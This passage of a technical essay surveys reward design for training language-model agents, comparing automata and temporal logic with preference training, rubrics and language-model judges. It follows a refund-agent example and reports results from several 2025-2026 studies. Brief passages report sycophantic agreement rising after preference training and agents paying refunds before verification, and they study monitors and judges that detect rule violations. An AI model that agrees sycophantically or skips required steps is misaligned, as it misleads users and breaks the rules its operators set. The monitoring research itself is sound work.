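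Hu and colleagues take the other option and change the objective deliberately. They trained agents on computer tasks such as repairing a damaged data warehouse. A program builds each task from a complete correct solution, so it can score the agent's files after every turn. The total reward is

R = (1 if the rollout passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 Φ(final files),

with no deduction at the end. Any pass earns 1.25 and any failure at most 0.25, so no single failed rollout can outscore a success. Averages can still come out the other way. A strategy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.125 on average, and one that never passes but always reaches Φ = 0.9 earns 0.225.

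Hu and colleagues tested the progress rewards by training the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B with and without them. On 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a separate benchmark, the average score was 0.25 before training, 0.25 after training on pass-or-fail rewards and 0.29 after training with progress rewards. The number of tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from one (6%) to two (11%). Each training step also took about half as much computing time. Partial credit therefore has a use on long tasks, though the improvement in results is small.

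Their potential doesn't need an automaton, however. It accounts for dependencies by giving each part of the work no more credit than its weakest prerequisite. But it is computed only from the files, so two agents that produce the same files in a different order get the same reward. That suits a data warehouse but wouldn't suit the refund agent, whose records might show one verification and one refund whichever came first. Other researchers get finer credit from the training algorithm instead of the task. In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents get no reward until the task ends, and the method adds a separate advantage for each step to the one for the whole rollout.

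### Having the history and tracking the state

This argument is weakest where it claims that a transcript makes the automaton's memory redundant. The model still has to work out the current state from the transcript, and it can get this wrong, just as a person who can read every move of a chess game can still lose track of the board.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies whether agents learn to track a state when reward is their only training signal. Each task is a hidden automaton that reads a sequence of symbols. The agent chooses the next symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it earns a reward of 1 at the end if the automaton accepts the sequence. Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can compute the best achievable reward and train a probe, a simple classifier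 that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity.

Most of the agents were small recurrent networks trained with PPO. When Allchin instead trained such networks directly on the true state, they learned to track it almost perfectly, so any failure when training with reward was due to learning rather than a lack of capacity. In one family of tasks, the agents had to determine whether a binary number, revealed digit by digit, was divisible by k. They earned 97% of the best achievable reward for k = 2 but only 46% for k = 11.

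Allchin found that agents failed more often on permutation automata, a property that a designer can check before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so different states stay different after the same input. He generated 153 random automata and counted a failure when the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. The agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. One possible reason is that random later symbols scramble the effect of an early choice, so the final reward carries almost no information about it.

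The refund automaton is not a permutation automaton, because a verification sends both q0 and q1 to q1. No LTLf formula has a permutation automaton with more than one state as its smallest automaton. In a permutation automaton, repeating a symbol often enough always returns the machine to the state it started in, so any symbol that changes the state creates a cycle when repeated. The counter-free automata that correspond to LTLf have no such cycles. LTLf therefore can't express the worst class in Allchin's study, although the 20 failures on other automata show that a rule LTLf can express isn't necessarily easy to learn. Allchin also extracted automata from seven real process logs, including loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents could learn all seven.

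The study gives some support to showing an agent the automaton's state on harder tasks. In one version of the divisibility task with k = 5, the agent saw an extra symbol at each step that revealed the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. The agent's reward rose from about 50% to 90% of the best achievable, even though the history already determined the state. Potential-based shaping, with potentials computed from the automaton, also helped on a task about odd and even counts. The network came to represent the state about as well as when Allchin trained it to predict the state directly.

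### The test on a language model

Allchin repeated parts of the study with Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from 2024. The model read the steps as a log of tool calls with renamed symbols and had to answer with a single action and no written reasoning. On the k = 5 task with eight steps, reward did not trend upward in any of three PPO runs of 300 iterations. Two runs ended at 53% of the best achievable reward, about where they had started, and the other fell to 27%. PPO did raise reward on a task that only required completing a few steps in order, which is closer to the refund agent's job.

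Results varied more on a k = 7 task, in which the model chose 80% of the symbols. Five of six runs briefly came close to the best achievable reward. Four of those then collapsed to 13%, which is below random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier level. In two collapsed models that Allchin examined, the probe could still read the state well. Since these models still tracked the state but chose symbols poorly, adding the automaton's state to the input might not have prevented the collapse.

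Longer histories made tracking harder. Allchin also trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the state directly. For k of 3 or more, the models recovered about half of the state after eight steps but only 13% to 25% after 24, and the larger models did no better. He calls the language-model work a feasibility check. Its main limitation is that the models weren't allowed to write out their reasoning, since a model that can write down a running count doesn't have to hold it in its activations.

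### Putting the state back into the prompt

Yuan and Xie tested the remedy directly. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling a grid with numbers that obey inequality signs). The model made one move at a time and received a reward of 1 only for solving the puzzle. One version was given the starting board and its own moves so far, another was given every board and every move, and a third was given only the current board. At test time, a separate model supplied the boards by predicting the result of each move.

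| Puzzle | Starting board and moves | All boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.1% | 44.4% | 75.0% |

The starting board and the moves determine the current board exactly, so all versions had the same information. On two of the three puzzles, the model that had to reconstruct the board hardly learned anything. Removing the history when the model was given the current board helped further, which Yuan and Xie attribute to misleading patterns in the extra text.

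Their theoretical analysis supports the same conclusion. They bound how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, and this bound grows with the mismatch between the situations the two policies encounter. For a model that works from its history, each distinct history is a separate situation. With three possible events per step, ten steps allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories, whereas the refund automaton sorts them all into four states. If a learned predictor supplies the state and errs with probability ε, the bound gains a term 2H³ε for a task of H steps. But these are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning from histories must take more data, and pretraining already teaches a model a great deal about which histories are alike.

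Another of their experiments separates tracking the board from assigning credit to moves. They replaced GRPO's single advantage per rollout with the true value of each move, computed by a puzzle solver. The version given only the starting board and moves then reached 54.8% on Futoshiki, compared with 64.8% for the version given the current board. Much of its earlier trouble therefore seems to have come from the lack of credit for individual moves. This supports the case for partial credit, although the solver provides far more guidance than a four-state automaton.

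The puzzle results probably overstate the problem for real agents. A Sokoban board is far more complicated than a record of whether a verification has happened, and an agent's transcript usually includes the results of its tool calls as well as its actions. Yuan and Xie also forbade written reasoning because, they explain, a model that could reason step by step often predicted future boards, which would have blurred the comparison. An agent that reasons before it acts can likewise note that the customer's identity is still unverified.

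If an agent does lose track, a program can run the automaton beside it and add a line to the prompt, such as "verified; one refund awaits confirmation". Brindise and colleagues likewise point out that a conventional agent's policy needs access to the reward machine's state as well as the environment's. The automaton's state would then be part of the model's input, during training and in use, and the reward could still come from an ordinary check on the outcome.

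### How far the argument goes

Reward machines were attractive in grid worlds because they made learning faster, but this gave language-model developers little reason to adopt them. Replay doesn't carry over to GRPO, memory matters mainly where transcripts are incomplete or hard to track, and developers can get partial credit from other kinds of program. These reasons account for a modest part of why formal temporal specifications have rarely been used to train language models, and they mostly explain the lack of interest among people who wanted faster training.

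A model's ability to read its whole history doesn't explain why so few developers use an automaton simply to define the reward. The history may show that the model paid a refund before the verification, but not that doing so was wrong. Checking the outcome won't reveal the mistake either if the customer ends up with the right amount of money.

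## Preference judgements on whole responses

For years, developers usually corrected language models by asking people which of two complete responses they preferred. This practice could explain why formal temporal specifications were rarely used as rewards. Preference judgements may have displaced formal rules that would have worked, or developers may have used them for tasks where nobody could write a rule.

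### From two responses to one score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The formula is a convenient way to turn choices into something a computer can optimise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it isn't a claim that human values are literally a single number.

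To score new responses, the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number at the last token of the response. Training minimises the average of −log P over the annotators' choices, where P is the probability the model assigns to each choice.

### From video clips to chat responses

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the modern version of this method for goals that people can recognise but can't easily specify. They trained simulated robots, and programs that play Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically chose within five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the robots learned nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less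 than an hour of their own time.

Those annotators judged short clips rather than whole attempts. The reward model scored each step based only on what the agent observed and did around that moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its step scores. Such a reward can't express the refund rule unless the observation records whether a verification has happened. Without that record, the traces v-r-c and r-v-c would have equal sums because they contain the same three events. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network with memory could score whole sequences instead.

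Researchers had also used other rewards to train text generators with reinforcement learning. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives the example of ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. From 2019, researchers applied preference training to language models, first on narrow tasks such as summarising.

OpenAI developed the version that became standard and used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Each reinforcement learning episode consisted of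 one prompt, one response and one score from the reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Preference training had few formal rules to replace. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and each attempt was a single response with no required procedure. Yang and colleagues' driving experiment, the earliest known attempt to train a language model on temporal specifications, came a year later.

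### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Preference training is no longer central to training language models. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits verifiable rewards with the recent advances in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work. The Mellum 2 team skipped it because a program could check every prompt in the model's reinforcement-learning data. This avoided a separate reward model whose noise might dominate the training signal (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

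Other developers keep a preference stage but rely less on new human judgements. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 was trained first to imitate good answers, then with DPO, and then with verifiable rewards. The DPO data includes 125,000 pairs from a heuristic and another 125,000 that a GPT model judged. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model and collects no new labels. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

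Preference training can explain only part of why temporal rules are rarely used. These rules fit agent work best, but developers now often train agents with checks on the outcome instead of preferences, so the appeal of preferences can't be what keeps temporal rules out of those training runs today.

### Why people compare instead of specifying

The first argument for using preferences is that people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. The backflip supports this, since Christiano and colleagues did not see how to write a reward for it by hand. They also found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them absolute scores. The argument is hard to dispute for qualities such as warmth or clarity. It is much weaker for a rule such as "no refund before verification", which a company has probably already written into its policy. InstructGPT's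 training also used written rules, because Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed instructions about what to prefer.

A comparison also needs no vocabulary of events. Nobody has to define v, r and c or decide where one step ends, because the reward model learns which features of the text predict the choice. This removes two of the five requirements for a temporal reward, the propositions and the labeller. But the developer can't tell from the resulting number why a response scored badly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one reason for the later move to explicit lists of criteria.

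The last argument for preference judgements is that the same procedure works for every task. InstructGPT's contractors ranked stories, summaries, answers and rewritten paragraphs in the same way, and one reward model was trained on all of the rankings. A developer using temporal specifications would need different rules for each kind of request, and could not write a sensible rule for most stories. This is a powerful argument for a company building a general chatbot, but generality matters little to a company that wants one reliable refund agent.

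### What the annotator can't see

Annotators can only judge what they see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the standard reward for their robot tasks because a person watching a video can't see torque. Similarly, a refund agent's final message, "Your refund is on its way", can be identical whether the agent verified the customer before paying, after paying or not at all. Annotators who read only that message have no basis for preferring the compliant agent, however many of them there are.

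The developer can also show annotators the tool log. Annotators might then catch a premature refund in a log of three calls, but they would find it harder in a log of fifty. A short program can do the same check without error.

A choice between two responses also doesn't identify which step was wrong. If an agent greets the customer well, pays too early and then apologises gracefully, the annotator's choice reflects all three steps. The reward model may therefore learn something other than what the annotator had in mind. Preference training can also change behaviour that the data was not about. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the preference data was not about sycophancy, but the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user believes even when it is wrong, more than doubled after the preference stage.

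### How many comparisons a rare rule needs

Suppose the refund agent breaks the rule in 1% of its attempts. If annotators compare two independent attempts at the same request, about 2% of pairs will contain one compliant and one noncompliant response. Suppose also that annotators see the log and notice the violation half the time. When they notice it, they always choose the compliant response. Otherwise, they choose on other grounds, which favour neither response.

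Only one comparison in a hundred then reflects the rule. To have a 95% chance of collecting at least one such comparison, the developer needs 299 comparisons, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But one is weak evidence, because the annotator might have preferred that response for another reason. The developer needs to know how often the compliant response wins among the pairs that differ on the rule. If annotators notice the difference half the time and otherwise choose at random, it wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of them.

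The next table gives the number of comparisons an analyst would need for an 80% chance of telling this win rate from an even split at the 5% significance level. It also gives the corresponding lead in Bradley–Terry score.

| Annotators notice | Compliant response wins | Score lead | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | about 1,450 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.51 | about 6,200 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | about 39,000 |
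| 0% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The analyst in this calculation already knows the rule and looks only at the relevant pairs, whereas a reward model has to find the pattern among many others. Correcting for tests of a million candidate patterns would raise the first figure to about 7,600. That is still small next to InstructGPT's hundreds of thousands of comparisons, although comparisons from the same ranking overlap and so each adds less information. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent a reward model from learning the rule. It becomes a serious obstacle when annotators seldom notice violations, or when the agent improves. At one violation in 10,000 attempts, every figure in the last column would be about a hundred times larger.

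More data makes the estimate of the 1.10 lead more precise but doesn't make the learned rule stricter, so other qualities can still outweigh it. Suppose annotators prefer a friendly response to a blunt one 80% of the time when both treat the rule alike, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39. If the two effects add up, a friendly agent that pays too early scores 0.29 higher than a blunt agent that verifies first. Yet 60% of annotators would choose the blunt agent, because the half who notice the violation would all choose it, as would a fifth of the rest. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three percentages, because annotators who notice the violation treat the rule as absolute, whereas friendliness can offset a violation in the score.

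The bias can also run the other way. An agent that skips verification finishes sooner, and annotators who miss the violation may prefer its response for that reason. If these annotators always choose the faster response, the compliant one wins exactly half of the pairs and the signal disappears.

A developer would have trouble seeing any of this in the usual measure of a reward model's quality, which is how often it predicts people's choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, give or take 0.4 points, and the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model that ignored the refund rule would be right on 50% of the relevant pairs instead of 75%. Those pairs are 2% of the total, so its overall accuracy would fall by half a point.

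Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal, and suggest that annotators could edit responses or write critiques instead. They also say that one could maximise the preference score subject to a limit on harmful behaviour, which would suit an absolute rule better than adding the rule to the score. But if the rule is known, a program can apply it to every rollout without inferring it from anyone's choices.

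### Marking errors inside a response

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators mark faulty passages in answers to factual questions. They trained one reward model for each kind of error, plus an ordinary preference model for comparison.

| What the reward model judges | Unit it scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
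| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | whole response, in pairs | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | whole response, in pairs | 57.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both models had to pick the better of two responses. Annotators also agreed more on specific errors than on overall preferences. Marking errors and comparing responses each took them about six minutes per question.

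The language model received a reward after each segment during training. Human evaluators found fewer factual errors in its answers than in those of a model trained on overall preferences. When they judged overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be chance. The result was clearer in a separate test on toxic language, where scoring the text after every sentence reduced measured toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while a single score at the end reduced it to 0.130.

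A temporal reward needs steps and a labeller that assigns each step a yes-or-no property, and this method supplies both. Wu and colleagues added up the segment scores, so the reward contained no explicit rule about order, although an automaton could have read the same labels. They point out that the error types and segment size have to suit the task and take considerable manual work to define. The method therefore lacks the generality that made whole-response comparisons attractive. The textbook lists fine-grained feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail.

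Later work mostly tries to locate errors without asking people to mark them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that human preferences between segments are hard to collect, and suggests rating each segment separately. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score of a whole response among its sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, changes the reward model instead. He tested standard reward models of several sizes on pairs of responses. Given the full text, they scored the better one higher 84% to 94% of the time, but their scores halfway through the responses were right only 48% to 60% of the time. He added two terms to the training loss, one to pull each intermediate score towards the final score and one to keep neighbouring scores close together. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and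 89%, depending on the model, while final accuracy barely changed. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers and gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake.

Such a model might assign a refund agent's penalty to the premature refund itself, but only if the final score reflects the violation, because the model's intermediate scores are forecasts of that final score. If annotators never noticed premature refunds, the model's training gives it no basis for predicting a penalty.

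### Letting the rule choose the winner

Preference training does not require a person to choose the better response. The textbook describes how developers create preference pairs automatically from instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes one poem with the letter constraint in its prompt and another without it. In the training example, both poems are paired with the prompt that includes the constraint, and the first is marked as preferred.

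A temporal specification can do the same. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a model checker to rank driving instructions. For the refund agent, a developer would sample several attempts at one request, run the automaton on each log, and pair each attempt that obeys the rule with each one that breaks it. Six compliant attempts and two violations give twelve pairs. The automaton detects every violation recorded in the log, so the compliant attempt is always preferred, and the developer can collect as many of these pairs as training needs instead of relying on the 2% that occur naturally.

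In the goldfish example, the poem written without the constraint was also the weaker poem, so the pair doesn't isolate the rule. A model can still satisfy a rule vacuously, so other pairs have to favour finishing the job. Turning the automaton's verdict into a pair also loses information about which call broke the rule, because the pair records only that one attempt was better than the other.

A developer who already uses GRPO would do better to use the automaton's score directly. Preference pairs make more sense for a developer with a preference stage like Olmo 3's, where a heuristic and a language model already choose the preferred responses. Adding the refund rule to that stage would require a labeller and a four-state automaton, but no change to the training algorithm.

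## Rubrics and language-model judges as the usual alternative

For tasks where no program can check the answer, developers now often have another language model, the judge, apply a rubric to each rollout. A rubric is written in plain English, but like a temporal specification, it states the criteria before training starts. This makes rubrics a closer alternative to formal rules than preference judgements, which don't require stated criteria.

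### A reward from a checklist

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards used a fixed set of propositions about refusals. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead gave every prompt its own rubric. Each of its k items has a weight wⱼ and a criterion cⱼ, which is 1 if the response y to the prompt x satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ.

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of items.

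One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but safe practice is to start with about 150. The rubric's items include applying the formula correctly, recommending about 150, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for 20,166 medical prompts and 20,625 scientific ones. The average rubric has 7.5 items. Each item is classed as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

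They also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best. Compared with training on the judge's ratings without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

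| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the reference answer alone, and turning it into a rubric adds about four points. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so some of the 31% may come from responses that suit that judge. This is less likely to explain the smaller gain on the multiple-choice test.

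Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary verifiable reward is a special case of their formula, a rubric with one item of weight 1 whose criterion is an exact match or a unit test. The same is true of a temporal specification, since c₁ can be defined as 1 when an automaton accepts the tool log. A rubric can therefore include a formal temporal rule among its items. In practice, though, the items are English sentences that a language model evaluates.

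### Rubrics in 2026

Chen and colleagues trace how rubrics, first used to evaluate finished models, became a training signal. They define a rubric as a set of explicit, structured, verifiable criteria divided into mutually independent units. Some rubrics cover only the final output, while others cover the intermediate steps, to catch correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum as the general form of the reward.

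Gunjal and colleagues left tool use and agents for later work, and others soon took them up. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed this feedback into a four-item rubric. They combined the rubric score with a computed measure of whether the search found the right documents. The combined reward differed between rollouts in 44% of GRPO groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, which meant that many more groups gave a training signal.

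*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train agents that search the web and write reports, and *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used checklists to train agents that call tools while talking to a user. So rubrics are already used for the kind of work that temporal rules suit best.

### Two items that ignore order

Suppose the refund agent's rubric has two items of equal weight, "identity verified" and "refund issued". The traces v-r (verify, then refund) and r-v (refund, then verify) both score 1. No choice of weights can separate them, because the judge answers "yes" to both items for both traces. A judge that rates the whole conversation might detect the wrong order, but the rubric contains no instruction to check for it.

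Adding a third item, "verified before refunding", lowers the score of r-v, in which the agent refunds first and verifies afterwards, to 2/3. The new item is a temporal rule in English, and it is less exact than ¬r W v because it doesn't specify whether an agent that never issues a refund satisfies it. An agent that only verifies the customer scores 2/3 if the judge counts the item as satisfied and 1/3 if it doesn't. Either way, an agent that refunds before verifying scores at least as high as one that verifies and stops.

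The usual advice on writing rubrics makes this omission easy. Gunjal and colleagues want each item to be self-contained, so that a judge can assess it without looking at the others. An item about order can be self-contained, like the one in the bicarbonate rubric that requires the response to show the calculation before noting the adjusted dose. But the obvious way to turn a procedure into self-contained items is to write one for each step, which loses the order.

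### Rubrics with links between items

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, criticise the plain sum for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. In their method, an item can have prerequisites. If the judge gives item i a probability pᵢ of being satisfied, the method reduces it to

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ), multiplied over i's prerequisites j,

where λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. If verification is a strong prerequisite for the refund, an agent that refunds without ever verifying keeps only a fifth of the credit for the refund. A link with λ = 0 marks an item that applies only in certain situations. This helps against vacuous satisfaction, since an item about confirming refunds would then earn nothing when no refund took place.

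The links raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on three benchmarks for health, writing and law to 72.6, from 66.4 with the plain sum. A strict version that gave no credit after a failed prerequisite scored 64.0. But the links concern which items the finished response satisfies. In r-v, the agent has verified the customer by the end, so r-v still gets full credit.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, arranges its rubrics as trees. Some branches are sequential, meaning that a failure on one item makes all later items in the branch fail. "Sequential" refers to how the items depend on each other. In *QUEST*, Xie and colleagues adopted these rubric trees as training rewards, along with a separate reward for factual accuracy. Their trees evaluate the agent's final answer, so they don't record when the agent took each action.

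Zhang and colleagues do check the order of events. Each checklist item can name other items it depends on. At every step, a judge reads the conversation so far and reports which items are satisfied. An item earns its weight only if it has just become satisfied and everything it depends on was satisfied before that step. If the refund depends on the verification, the refund earns its weight in v-r but never in r-v, because there it is already complete when the verification happens.

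Assuming that satisfied items stay satisfied, the refund item earns its weight exactly when the trace satisfies

¬r U (v ∧ ¬r ∧ X F r).

In words, the agent performs a verification at some step, issues no refund at or before that step, and issues one later. This is a temporal specification, and the judge provides its labels.

The table below compares these methods for items of equal weight and a judge that makes no mistakes.

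| Reward | v-r | r-v | v only | r only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of two items | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain sum with "verified before refunding" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 or 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Strong prerequisite, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sequential items on the final result | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dependency checked at every step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ¬r W v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The step-by-step dependency comes closest to what a company would want. It rewards the right order and, unlike ¬r W v alone, doesn't give full marks for doing nothing after the verification. But it withholds credit for a premature refund without penalising it, so r-v scores the same as v alone. A company that considers a premature refund worse than no refund would need to add a penalty.

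Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples, with another language model simulating the tools. The trained model scored 8 to 12 points higher on three agent benchmarks than a version trained only to imitate good conversations. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate what the dependencies contributed. The researchers also found that assigning rewards to individual steps could amplify the noise from the judge and the simulated tools and destabilise training. One argument for reward machines is that they can attach a penalty to the exact step that caused it, and this finding weakens that argument in settings where the labels are unreliable.

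Another option is to have the judge compare the order of steps itself. *SkillCoach* (2026) gives a judge the expected order of an agent's main steps and a numbered record of what happened. The judge works out the observed order, compares it with the expected one, and checks that each intermediate product existed before the agent used it. The language model does all the temporal reasoning, so the reward depends on how well it does this.

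### Progression, a rule rewritten after every event

Alamdari and colleagues tested this ability by comparing judges with their method, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). In TRAC, a language model only labels the events at each step. A program then checks their order using LTL progression, which rewrites the rule after each event into the rule that the rest of the trace must satisfy.

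Take G(r → F c), "every refund is later confirmed". "Always" splits into a demand on the present step and the same demand on the rest of the trace. "Eventually" is met if its formula holds now, and otherwise carries over unchanged. Applied to v-r-c, this gives:

| Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Start | G(r → F c) |
| v | G(r → F c) |
| r | F c ∧ G(r → F c) |
| c | G(r → F c) |

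The refund adds a requirement for a confirmation, and the confirmation removes it. These formulas play the same role as the automaton's states, and F c corresponds to "a refund awaits confirmation". If the formula reduces to "false", the agent has broken the rule. For ¬r W v, this happens at the first event of r-v-c.

An automaton would give the same verdicts on these rules. Alamdari and colleagues chose progression because it keeps each rule separate and readable. The program can report which rule the agent broke, and a company can add a rule without building a new automaton.

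Alamdari and colleagues prove that the method's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labeller is perfect, meaning that it reports every relevant true proposition and no false ones. The proof guarantees nothing if the labeller makes mistakes, and in one of the three test environments the language models got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. The method can also return "neither yet" when the outcome is already settled, though they cite earlier work that found this rare in realistic rules.

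### Judges against the monitor

The three environments were the truck-delivery problem, the cooking game and the science laboratory. Several language models acted as agents, received rules to follow and sometimes broke them. The delivery problem had 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 and loading a given package at most once. One cooking rule required the agent to examine any item immediately after taking it. The researchers then compared four ways of finding violations in the logs:

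- A zero-shot judge reads the log and the rules in English.
- A few-shot judge also sees examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- A label-assisted judge sees the same examples and a correct list of the propositions true at every step.
- TRAC uses a language model to label the steps and progression to apply the rules.

They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if most of a method's positive verdicts are correct and it misses few actual positives. Averaged over 40 runs, TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and with small models as labellers it outperformed the largest models used as judges. The most informative comparison is with the judges that were given correct labels. The labels did not reliably improve their scores, so the judges' main difficulty was apparently reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising them.

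The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from the same monitor running on perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an English rule differently lost points even if its reading was reasonable. The monitor can also be wrong when it disagrees with a judge, because it restarts each rule after every verdict to catch repeated violations. With ¬r W v, the verification would satisfy the rule, the monitor would restart it, and the refund that followed would count as a violation. This problem disappears if v means "the customer is verified" and stays true.

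The judges also had a harder task than they would have when providing a training reward, since they had to match every violation to the right action and the right rule. In a second set of experiments, Alamdari and colleagues asked only whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. They generated lists of unrelated observations involving colours, shapes, numbers and animals, so labelling was trivial. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

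The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which means "A happens at some point, and B happens later". When the researchers increased the distance between A and B from 1 step to 1,000, smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and fell almost to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events, and under this rule the strongest models also became less accurate as the distance increased.

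Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step described more objects. On both tests, smaller models became less accurate even with simple rules, and the strongest models did so with complex rules. Neither precise wording nor adding the LTL formula to the prompt reliably helped.

The models in these tests, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Even these models could handle a single rule of the form "A and later B", which is about as complicated as the refund rule. The experiments are therefore a reason not to use a judge for dozens of rules on a long log, but a much weaker reason to distrust one on a single rule and a short log.

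### Planted faults at a refund desk

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on almost exactly the refund case. The written procedure at his simulated support desk requires the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it, but the payment tool works even if the agent skips this step. He copied correct six-step runs and planted one fault in each copy. In 50 of the copies, the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, and its reply to the customer stays the same.

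Four types of fault leave the reply unchanged. For these, a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type. It flagged the fault-free originals exactly as often, so its verdicts contained no information about the faults.

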